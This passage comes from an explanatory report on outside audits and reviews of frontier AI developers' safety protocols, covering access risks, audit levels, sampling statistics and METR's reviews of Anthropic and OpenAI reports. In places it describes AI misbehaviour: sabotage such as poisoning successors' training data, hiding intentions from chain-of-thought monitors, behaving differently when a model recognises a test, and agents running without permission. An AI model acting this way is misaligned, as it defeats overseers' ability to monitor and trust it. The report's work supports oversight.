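| See the developer's test results | – | Low | Medium | High |

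Every type of access carries some risk, and changing the model's internals is the most dangerous overall. The matrix also shows that documents need as much protection as the model, since a leaked test report could show an attacker where the safeguards are weak.

For each risk, Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual controls. To guard against theft, the developer would provide a workspace from which nobody can export data, both sides would log and review each session, and the contract would require the evaluator to destroy its data afterwards. Login details would expire automatically when a review ended. An evaluator that discovered a dangerous ability would have to tell the developer within a set number of hours. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for the technical controls and have the two sides share responsibility for nearly all the others.

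In the last part of the plan, developers, evaluators and policymakers would agree on common terms for access, develop shared standards for granting and revoking it, and update the matrix as they learn from incidents.

The ratings are a useful checklist, but they are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of their examples are attacks by criminals or rival companies, which don't show how often evaluators cause leaks. The matrix also has no column for what a review would miss without each type of access. A developer that wants to refuse a request can find a reason in every row, even though Hurel and colleagues oppose blanket restrictions. Destroying data would also make it harder for a second team to check the first team's work, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

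### Testing without permission

Once a model is on the market, outsiders can test it without an invitation, but they may lose their accounts if they break the company's terms of service. Longpre and colleagues noted in a March 2024 piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute that researchers often had no formal way to appeal. The company could also sue them, which is less likely but more frightening. In the United States, it could invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, or a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works.

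Companies have used such arguments. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed, partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Security researchers found the copyright rule such an obstacle that they sought and won an exemption from it.

The legal part of the two-part safe harbour that researchers requested in their 2024 letter is a promise by companies not to sue. If a dispute arose, researchers would have to justify their actions afterwards, so the promise would not protect a criminal who merely claimed to be doing research. It also would not bind prosecutors, because a company can waive only its own claims.

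A technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts from suspension and similar restrictions. This is harder to run, because a researcher trying to make a model misbehave looks much like an attacker. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent third parties could help by reviewing applications in advance or by looking at suspensions that seem unfair. Without such an arrangement, the risk of suspension would deter honest researchers but not attackers, who don't care about the terms of service.

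Of the companies the researchers examined, OpenAI offered the broadest legal protection. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, it extended this protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Cohere, a Canadian developer, permitted deliberate stress tests and attacks on its models but did not explicitly promise legal protection. Google and Meta protected only traditional security research, such as work on unauthorised account access. Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. These were the terms in March 2024, but companies can change them at any time, so researchers have to read the current version before they start.

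Open-weight models avoid most of these problems, because researchers can download them and study their internals on their own computers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025, all done without the companies' involvement.

### Who controls publication

Reviewers who want access to non-public information usually have to give up some control over their reports. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for secrets, and METR says its conclusions and tone did not change. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the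 evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

METR considers a check for secrets reasonable because it lets developers share technical details they would otherwise withhold. The check requires security experts and lawyers, but it is less clear why communications staff need to be involved.

Deletions can remove useful evidence from a report without changing its conclusions. Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had cut from its report on GPT-5: some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, background on an interim report to OpenAI, and details of a checklist of assurances from the company. Readers could still learn what METR concluded, but without the exact wording of the assurances, they were less able to judge how much OpenAI had promised.

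A redacted report is more useful when the reviewer has seen the full text and is allowed to describe what is missing. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR discussed the redactions in its review. METR also reviewed a later version of the report and published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences. Readers who can't see the deleted passages then have the opinion of someone who has seen them. They still have to take the reasoning on trust, as with METR's redacted November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research.

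A delay in publishing a review can matter as much as cuts to its text. METR's review of the sabotage report appeared on March 12, five weeks after Claude Opus 4.6 went on sale. By then it could inform customers and later decisions, but not the decision to release the model.

The absence of a published review is hard to interpret, because if a developer blocked a critical report, the public might never learn that the review had taken place. METR's confidentiality rules cover its relationships with developers, and METR warns its staff that even confirming that they don't have access to something can reveal information. A public list of each model's outside testers, which British parliamentarians requested from Google in 2025, would partly fix this.

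## How reviewers judge a protocol and how sure they can be

Reviewers need to compare the evidence with something, either the developer's own safety framework, a law, a technical standard, or the reviewers' own view of how much risk is acceptable. A company can pass against one of these and fail against another on the same evidence.

### Choosing a standard

The developer's framework is the easiest standard to apply, since the company has already agreed to it, but it may also be the easiest to meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

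Many commitments were missing or vague. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. If a model crossed a danger threshold and executives carried on without discussing a pause, a reviewer could not call this a breach, because the company had promised only that it might consider one. Several frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors, so a company's models could become more dangerous every year without violating the framework, as long as its rivals' models did too.

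Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written, which may differ from what they do. They also checked whether a commitment was included rather than how good it was. A careful company with a thin document would therefore score badly, though a compliance reviewer would have the same thin document to work from.

Using a law as the standard can still lead the reviewer back to the company's own text. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that California's frontier AI law lets companies design their own risk management and publish the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues found it legally unclear what counts as a violation.

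Technical standards work well in mature fields. Information security, for example, has an international standard, ISO 27001, and Anthropic is certified as meeting it. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported in September 2026 that AI auditing had no comparable standard for what a rigorous audit involves. The companies that signed the White House accord that month agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 but have until January 31 to put minimum standards for technical safety controls in place, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The auditors could therefore start work before those standards exist, and the companies will write the standards themselves.

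Reviewers who rely on their own view of acceptable risk avoid the problem of weak rules. METR did this when it judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models to be low. But two competent reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the risk is low enough. Company frameworks don't help much to settle such disagreements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science on AI risks, notes that they typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Before they look at the results, reviewers can at least say what level of risk they would accept.

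### Checking the developer's evidence or gathering new evidence

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's work, from robustness assessment, in which they test the model with their own methods.

Replication is one of three ways outsiders can confirm a developer's work. They rerun the developer's tests, usually those with surprising results or scores close to a danger threshold. This requires a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. Even then, the scores may differ slightly because models do not always give the same answer twice.

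A methodology review examines whether a test measures the right thing. A biology test may measure general knowledge of microbes rather than the ability to make a weapon, and a hacking exercise may mostly measure puzzle-solving skill. Reviewers can find such flaws by reading the test's design, but they will miss mistakes the developer made while running the test.

In a holistic review, outsiders follow the developer's argument from the test results to the decision. They look for reasoning errors, such as treating a failure to find a danger as proof that there is none. But they work from documents, which describe how a safeguard should work, and it may not work that way under attack.

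Robustness assessments can catch problems that the developer's methods would miss. METR has its own set of tasks for measuring how well a model does AI research without help, and Apollo Research has its own methods for detecting deception. If an outside team reaches the developer's conclusion using different methods, the conclusion is more credible, because the two teams are less likely to have made the same mistake. Robustness assessment also includes adversarial testing, in which outsiders try to get past the safeguards as a criminal would. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but testers may fail only because they lacked skill or time.

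The Forum also counts supplementation, in which outside experts help the developer design or run its internal tests. This can improve the tests, but it is not really a review, and an expert who designed a test should not later confirm it.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a few confirmatory checks may be enough for a model far below any danger threshold, and that models near or past one might need both confirmation and robustness assessment. This is a sensible way to use scarce reviewers, but the developer's own tests usually determine how far the model seems to be from the threshold. A faulty internal test could therefore make a model seem safer than it is and also lead reviewers to examine it less closely.

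### A compliance review, step by step

All these methods assess models and safeguards. To find out whether a company kept its promises, a reviewer has to examine the company itself. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this.

First, the company chooses a reviewer. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a large accounting firm, which knows compliance work, with an evaluator like METR, which knows frontier AI.

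Next, the company decides what evidence to share. Organisation charts and board minutes show how it intends to govern itself, while internal reports and approval emails show whether its procedures exist in practice. The reviewer can interview staff and sit in on meetings to learn what people do from day to day, and can check technical claims against test results and system logs. Each kind of evidence makes the findings more reliable, but the more sensitive kinds would do more damage if they leaked.

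The hardest step is to turn the framework's promises into something a reviewer can check. Suppose a company has promised that its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, will stay accurate after release. A reviewer can't easily answer yes or no to that. The company, or a firm it hires, therefore breaks the promise down into controls, which are specific measures such as these:

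- Two named employees monitor the safety case.
- The company reviews its list of threats every quarter.
- The team meets to discuss the safety case after each release.

The company puts the controls in place before the review. The reviewer then tests a random sample of the controls for each promise and reports any failures. The controls give staff much clearer instructions than the framework does. But a company that writes its own controls can make them easy to meet, and a reviewer who only checks whether each one is met would not notice, so the reviewer should also judge whether the controls are enough to fulfill the promise.

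The company must also decide what to publish, from nothing to a detailed report, and what to do about a bad result. It could carry on as before, or delay a release until it has fixed the most important failures. If it decides before seeing the findings, it will find it harder to make excuses afterwards.

The last choice is when to hold reviews. Many industries hold them once a year, which is predictable but lets staff improve their behaviour just before the reviewer arrives. A company could instead schedule a review before each major release, when good behaviour matters most, but it would have to accept that the review might delay the release.

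These choices lead to very different reviews. In the least demanding version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads high-level documents and grades the company against the framework as written. The company announces that a review took place and does not delay any actions. In the most demanding version, accountants and technical experts examine every kind of evidence against detailed controls each year. The company publishes a summary and holds back certain actions until it complies in key areas. Both are third-party compliance reviews, so a company that says it has had one has not shown how demanding it was.

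Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to make companies follow their own frameworks more closely, partly because research in other fields has found that employees perform better when they expect an audit. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from their managers. Boards would learn more about what happens inside the company, and competitors would have some evidence that others were taking precautions too. These effects are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from other industries.

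The drawbacks are easier to predict. Reviews take up the time of managers, engineers and lawyers, and each outsider with access is another possible source of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Employees may also keep quiet for fear of retaliation, or because evidence that the company knew about a danger could be used against it in court. A reviewer may wrongly clear a company, which could be worse than having no review if it makes people less careful.

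Better-written frameworks would reduce the risk of a meaningless pass. Homewood and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's 2025 policy, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. They suggest replacing such clauses with conditions under which consultation is compulsory. A reviewer could then check whether any of those conditions arose and whether the company consulted anyone.

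### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how closely the auditors looked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for this purpose. A level is a grade for the audit, not for the company, so an audit at a high level could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditors take on trust | Recommended for |
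|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off, and a little internal information | Most of what the company tells them | All frontier AI, as a minimum |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view of the models' internals, safety documents, decision records, staff interviews | That the areas they sampled are typical and the company is not deceiving them | The companies closest to the state of the art, as a near-term goal |
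| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Pilot projects for now |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Pilot projects later, and perhaps eventually international agreements |

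At level 1, auditors might report that they spent three weeks testing a system and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, they might report that they had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Audits at these levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss deliberate fraud. Levels 3 and 4 aim to catch deliberate deception. Level 4 should catch it even when a well-resourced company takes every opportunity to cheat, so Brundage and colleagues think it might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

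A particular concern is that an audit can be right about one part of a company but misleading about the whole. Auditors might find that a company's main product is well protected but never learn about a riskier model that its staff use. They might approve a system a week before the company connects it to a new tool. Or they might find strong security around the public product but miss an internal server through which thieves could steal the model's weights. In higher-level audits, auditors examine more of the company and so make fewer of these errors.

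Better assurance is also more expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit would cost $300,000–600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at levels 3 and 4. Even the top figure is small for a company that spends billions on computing. The lack of methods is a bigger obstacle than the cost. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible, but hoped that research could make both possible in 2027.

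They described level 1 as the peak of current practice. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 roughly fits it, given the access METR had. Many other outside tests have lasted about a week or less, which is too short even for level 1.

The levels have some weaknesses. Several of the paper's 45 or so contributors work for organisations that carry out evaluations or would benefit if audits became common. The levels are also verbal grades without probabilities, so a reader can't tell how often a "moderate assurance" finding would be wrong. For some parts of an audit, though, a reviewer can calculate that error rate.

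### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a company made a large number of safety decisions last year, such as whether to approve a test result or grant an exception, and 5% of them broke its rules. A reviewer picks 20 decisions at random. Each has a 95% chance of being fine, so the chance that all 20 are fine and the company gets a clean report is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that the reviewer finds at least one breach is about 64%.

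If 5% of decisions break the rules, a reviewer would need to check 59 to have a 95% chance of finding a breach, because the chance of finding none is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. If a reviewer checks 20 decisions and finds no breaches, they can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of all the decisions broke the rules.

These figures assume that the reviewer chooses at random from a complete list much longer than the sample and recognises every breach. With a short list, the reviewer is more likely to find a breach. If the company made only 40 decisions and two broke the rules, a sample of 20 would include at least one of the two about 76% of the time. The reviewer could also check all 40.

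Random sampling is a poor way to find a single disastrous decision. If one of 200 decisions was a serious breach, a random sample of 20 would have a 10% chance of including it. It makes sense for reviewers to check every major decision, such as each model release, and to sample only the routine ones.

A similar calculation applies to tests of a model. Suppose that the model fails on a proportion p of trials, where a failure might mean giving dangerous help. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

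(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/300, or 1%. This means that if the true rate were 1% or higher, a run of 300 trials without a failure would occur at most about one time in 20. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the model is safe.

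A 1% failure rate could still be far too high. If people made a million dangerous requests, the model might help with 10,000 of them. Bringing the upper bound down to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure could kill thousands of people, even that bound would hardly meet the Pause letter's demand for safety "beyond a reasonable doubt".

Many public tests are too small to detect rare failures reliably. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how often a model that fails once in 1,000 trials would get a perfect score. It would get one 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, and 59% of the time on the larger AdvBench. A test would need about 3,000 requests to reduce the chance of a perfect score to 5%, but the largest one in the study had 2,100.

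However, a clean result is no evidence that the failure rate is near the upper bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when harmful answers are rare, sampling often finds none, and the lower bound is then zero. The true rate could be just under 1%, one in a billion or zero.

### Why attackers break the calculation

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the requests the model will receive in use. It also assumes that whoever marks the answers notices every failure and that the model does not change afterwards.

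Ordinary testing can easily violate these assumptions. Three hundred rewordings of one request are not 300 independent tests, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse most of the others. A single answer to a prompt may also be unrepresentative. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each prompt under 20 combinations of random settings. A single answer agreed with the majority of the 20 only 92.5% of the time. Testing each prompt three times raised this to 95%. Larger models may be more consistent, but a tester would have to check this.

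Medical researchers have the same difficulty with side effects. When a trial reports none, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they studied and for how long. A large trial proves little if nobody examined the patients properly. The same applies to a large AI test whose automatic marker misses subtle but dangerous answers.

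Deliberate attackers violate the most important assumption because they do not choose requests at random. They look for a request that works, learn from each refusal, and can reuse or share a successful method. A model could refuse all 300 requests in a test and still comply every time someone uses a trick that the test did not include.

Even attackers who learned nothing from failed attempts could succeed by persisting. If each independent attempt had a 1% chance of working, 300 attempts would give about a 95% chance of at least one success. A tester needs about the same number of trials without a failure to claim that a safeguard's failure rate is below 1%.

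For safeguards against misuse, reviewers can give more useful information by reporting how many experts attacked the safeguards, how long they spent, what access they had, and what they managed to do. Such a report doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate, but it lets readers compare the testers' effort with the effort a real attacker might be willing to make.

### Tests age quickly

A test can lose its value even if the testers did everything right. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, the test can no longer show how much more capable the next model is. The questions may also end up in a model's training data. Both problems arose with the public exploit-writing test that OpenAI gave Astra.

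A good new test can take so long to design and check that developers may have released a more capable model before it is ready. The problem is worse for outsiders, who often have access to a model so briefly that they can run only the tests they already have.

Findings go out of date too, sometimes within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. A company can change a model's risks without changing the model itself, by relaxing a filter or letting it use another tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, once or twice a year, hold extra reviews after releases and incidents, and monitor the model's behaviour continuously. These measures would help with changes to a system,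 but auditors would still need new tests as models improved.

### When a model recognises a test

Tests are also less reliable if a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. Researchers at the non-profit Transluce reported related evidence in August 2026, after giving frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user seemed to be. The differences were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. AI company employees run many of the tests that safety frameworks rely on, so these tests may make models look slightly more cautious than they are with ordinary customers.

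Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but that this is no longer visible in newer ones. A reviewer who finds nothing suspicious in the reasoning can therefore be less sure than before that the model was behaving normally.

If a model behaves better in tests than in use, running more trials doesn't solve the problem, because even 30,000 clean trials only give a very precise estimate of how it behaves in tests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not expect to be watched. Steinhardt objects that checking a random sample of real conversations would not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, and a reviewer would probably want to combine advance testing with checks on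 real use. Steinhardt says the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

Tests are still useful despite this evidence, because a model that succeeds at a dangerous task is capable of it, whether or not it recognized that it was being tested. The doubt is mainly about reassuring results, which a company needs in order to release a model.

### Auditing decisions and records

Reviewers can avoid some of these problems by auditing people's decisions instead. A model's behavior in a test cannot change whether the company ran the test on time or whether executives saw a bad result before they approved a release. At Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level, auditors read release checklists and decision records, then interview staff to find out whether the company works as its documents describe.

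The sampling calculation is also more trustworthy here, because past decisions don't change in response to a review, whereas attackers adapt to safeguards. If a reviewer picks 59 decisions at random from a complete list and finds no breach, that is good evidence that breaches are uncommon. Fifty-nine refusals by a model would be much weaker evidence about how it would respond to a skilled attacker.

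An incomplete list would undermine this. A company could leave out an embarrassing decision, and Homewood and colleagues warn that staff might move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace. Auditors can look for gaps by comparing the list with other records. For example, a large training run uses so much computing power that an unlisted one might show up in the company's computing accounts. They could do this thoroughly only at the higher assurance levels.

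Interviews can fill some of the gaps. Chiodo says that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, and that they mainly need access to people. But he and Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law, warn that auditors who work inside a company may become too friendly with its staff to criticise them.

A decision that relied on bad evidence is unsound even if its records are honest and complete. Suppose a company runs every test its framework requires, the model scores below the danger threshold, and the right people approve its release. An auditor could correctly report that the company had followed its rules, even if the tests were out of date or the model had scored below its true ability. Someone would still have to examine the tests to judge whether the release was safe.

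Auditors could also check whether the people who made the decision understood it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing what a developer's staff understand, and its authors found no earlier proposal to do this. Such audits could become more important as AI systems do more of developers' research. A developer might have a signed record for every decision but no employee who could explain why the evidence supported it.

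## What developers have revised after outside review

An outside finding can change a safety protocol only if someone with the authority to revise the protocol receives the finding, has to answer it by a deadline, and publishes the new version. Anthropic's policy covers receiving and publishing fairly well. In a full external review, Anthropic sends reviewers the Risk Report within a week of giving it to the board, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose any changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic then publishes the new text with a list of changes.

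The policy sets a deadline for reviewers but not for Anthropic, and it doesn't require the company to answer recommendations or explain why it rejects them. Executives also approve a report before sharing it with the board, so reviewers who receive it at about the same time as the board may be commenting on a decision the company has already made. Anthropic says it will try to have external reviews finished before the board's review.

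Reviewers may also need a developer's permission to publish criticism. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers must submit any publication for approval, and what they discover about an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information, so a tester whose warning OpenAI ignored could not publish it without approval. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved several, including METR's report on GPT-5.

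### Corrected reports

A company can respond to a finding by patching a safeguard, correcting a report or rewriting its protocol. Most well-documented cases are corrections to reports.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argues that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of its successors. The report describes the exercise as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later have under its own policy.

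METR received a draft of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on August 20. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the other material it saw: the company's internal review of the draft, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and written answers to a checklist of assumptions. METR wanted to compare those answers with what employees said in private. By publication it had interviewed only one employee, who had not seen the answers and did not substantially contradict them.

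One item on the checklist was whether training had put pressure on the models' chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning without giving them up, and anyone who monitors the reasoning will be falsely reassured. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report.

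METR sorts its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change a report's main conclusion, a significant one casts real doubt on a supporting claim, and a critical one probably undermines the conclusion. An earlier draft of the review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version had 9 minor and 3 significant. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more objections than the drop of 11 suggests. METR found no critical issues and agreed that the risk was low. However, it thought Opus 4 might recognise tests without mentioning this in its reasoning, which would make Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour less reliable.

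Anthropic also revised its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, during METR's review in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR began with an unredacted text on February 11 and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. It sent Anthropic a draft review on February 25 and received a revised report six days later. METR then removed two significant and six minor issues from its review. One of the significant issues concerned Anthropic's assumption that dangerous goals would mostly come from reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. METR had pointed out that they could also come from earlier stages of training.

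Anthropic settled some other objections in private messages. METR had worried that some training tasks might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR more about its automated scan for such tasks, including that the scan had failed on 4% of tasks and that people had done basic checks on those. METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor. That was reasonable, but Anthropic hadn't included this information in its own report, so only readers of METR's review would learn about the failures.

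Several of METR's objections remained after the revision. In the 2025 report, Anthropic had explicitly made its conclusion depend on the assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. METR thought the new report needed the same assumption, but Anthropic did not add it in the revision. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of the use of Claude Code, its programming tool, up from 10%. METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, though it said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been on sale for weeks without a major incident.

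### The sixteenth employee

METR's objections to an Anthropic staff survey show what a company will readily correct and what it may not. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent research that they could no longer rule much out. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 staff whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none thought so.

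Five of them had initially answered differently. Three had said it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had changed their minds or had been thinking of a different threshold. In its March review, METR called the summary somewhat overstated and worried that the follow-up might have pressured the five.

Anthropic had used the same survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, and METR began to review the section on automated research on March 6. Anthropic now told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In fact, 15 people had put the chance below 50% and one had not answered. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) has two versions. One covers the report as it stood in late April, and the other assumes that Anthropic would correct its sentence about the survey.

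The survey's design matters more than the missing answer. The lowest probability staff could choose was "below 50%", so someone who saw a 40% chance would have counted as support for the claim that the risk was very low. Staff also read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the company's stricter safeguards applied. METR suggested more neutral wording, more respondents and an option for chances below 1%. It also objected that AI could dramatically speed up research without fully automating it, for example if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

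METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

METR published the review on May 8, nine weeks after starting. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a more capable model that neither the report section nor the review covered.

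### A written answer to advice

OpenAI came closer to a full cycle of review and revision when it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model. It fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, to test whether a malicious user could bring it to the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. Few outside organisations have the computing power and expertise to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked several organisations to review its methods and results instead.

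Over several weeks, OpenAI shared training details and test records with the reviewers. They pointed out gaps that mattered for the decision and recommended improvements, and OpenAI changed the final training method as a result. It then published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

OpenAI's public reasons for rejecting advice make this the most useful case for anyone designing a review process. A company may be right to reject advice if a test is too expensive or a reviewer has misunderstood the system. When the company explains its decision publicly, other experts can judge the explanation, and the next reviewer knows which arguments to expect. OpenAI published its reasons voluntarily and for one model, and the account of how well the process went comes from OpenAI itself.

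OpenAI also asks specialists to test its models directly. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it gave biologists and other experts a version that refuses nothing and had them test their own scenarios from start to finish. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI used the scores as part of the evidence for its release decision, so the experts' work improved the assessment before it was finished rather than correcting it afterward.

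### A patched safeguard

A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems and found several weaknesses new to the company. METR (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had since fixed some of them, and that none severely undermined the main claims of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report.

Fixes like these are probably easier to get than other changes. The company and the attacker can both see that the attack worked, nobody has to change their mind about how dangerous the model is, and the reviewer can repeat the attack to check the repair. But the details usually have to stay secret, at least until the repair is finished. Readers of METR's summary can't tell how serious the remaining weaknesses were.

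### Google, Meta and private advice

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. xAI did not take part. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start running without the company's permission, and whether they would. It tested the companies' internal models, read the models' chains of thought and reviewed unpublished evidence about how each company controls its agents.

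According to METR's announcement, reposted by backlist as *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company got a private report about its own models. The companies could decide which of their secrets appeared in the public version but had no editorial control over it. This is better than the general veto Anthropic had over METR's reviews that spring. But if a company's weaknesses appear only in its private report, the public can't check whether it fixed them. A short public list of recommendations, with a deadline for each company to reply, would reveal little that an attacker could use.

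### Counting the changes

The table lists the cases in which an outside review or comment led to a change, leaving out work by government testers.

| What outsiders examined | What the developer changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sections affected by pressure on the models' reasoning, among others | Corrected report |
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Several arguments that METR had found weak | Corrected report |
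| OpenAI's retraining experiment on gpt-oss | The training method behind the assessment | Corrected report |
| Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report | The summary of a staff survey, a correction METR expected | Corrected report, if made |
| Anthropic's monitoring of its agents | Some of the weaknesses METR found | Patched safeguard |
| Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy | Two unclear passages | Rewritten protocol |

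The table lists three corrected reports and perhaps a fourth, one patched safeguard and one rewritten protocol. METR's reviews from autumn 2026 are left out because it is unclear whether they influenced Anthropic's later decision that it had met its research threshold.

Six cases are too few for firm conclusions, and they are not a representative sample. Five involve Anthropic and four involve METR, both of which publish more about their reviews than most organisations do. A company is also more likely to allow publication of a review that went well. Even so, it makes sense that corrected reports are the most common result, because METR's assignment was to assess Anthropic's reports, and a company can improve an argument in a week without delaying a product. None of the corrections in the table is known to have delayed a release or changed the consequences of reaching a danger threshold.

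The one protocol that was rewritten changed only modestly. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, readers pointed out that its definition of dangerously fast AI research was ambiguous. The policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could have meant either that AI systems improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant AI systems improving twice as fast and said that the substance had not significantly changed, although its changelog refers to "some substantive changes" to the definition.

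The reviews may also have influenced the protocol less directly. The current policy asks external reviewers to cover the same four topics that METR covered in 2025: whether the report gives enough information, how rigorous the analysis is, where the reviewer disagrees, and how to reduce the risks. It also lists the same four tests for redactions, but Anthropic had asked METR to apply those tests, so the 2025 review was partly a trial of the company's own design.

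### How Anthropic changed its own policy

Anthropic has made far larger revisions on its own initiative. The table gives the main changes since the first version of September 2023.

| Version | What became stronger | What became weaker or narrower |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards; outside expert input | Full testing every six months instead of three; no fixed tests named in advance |
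| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | The security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
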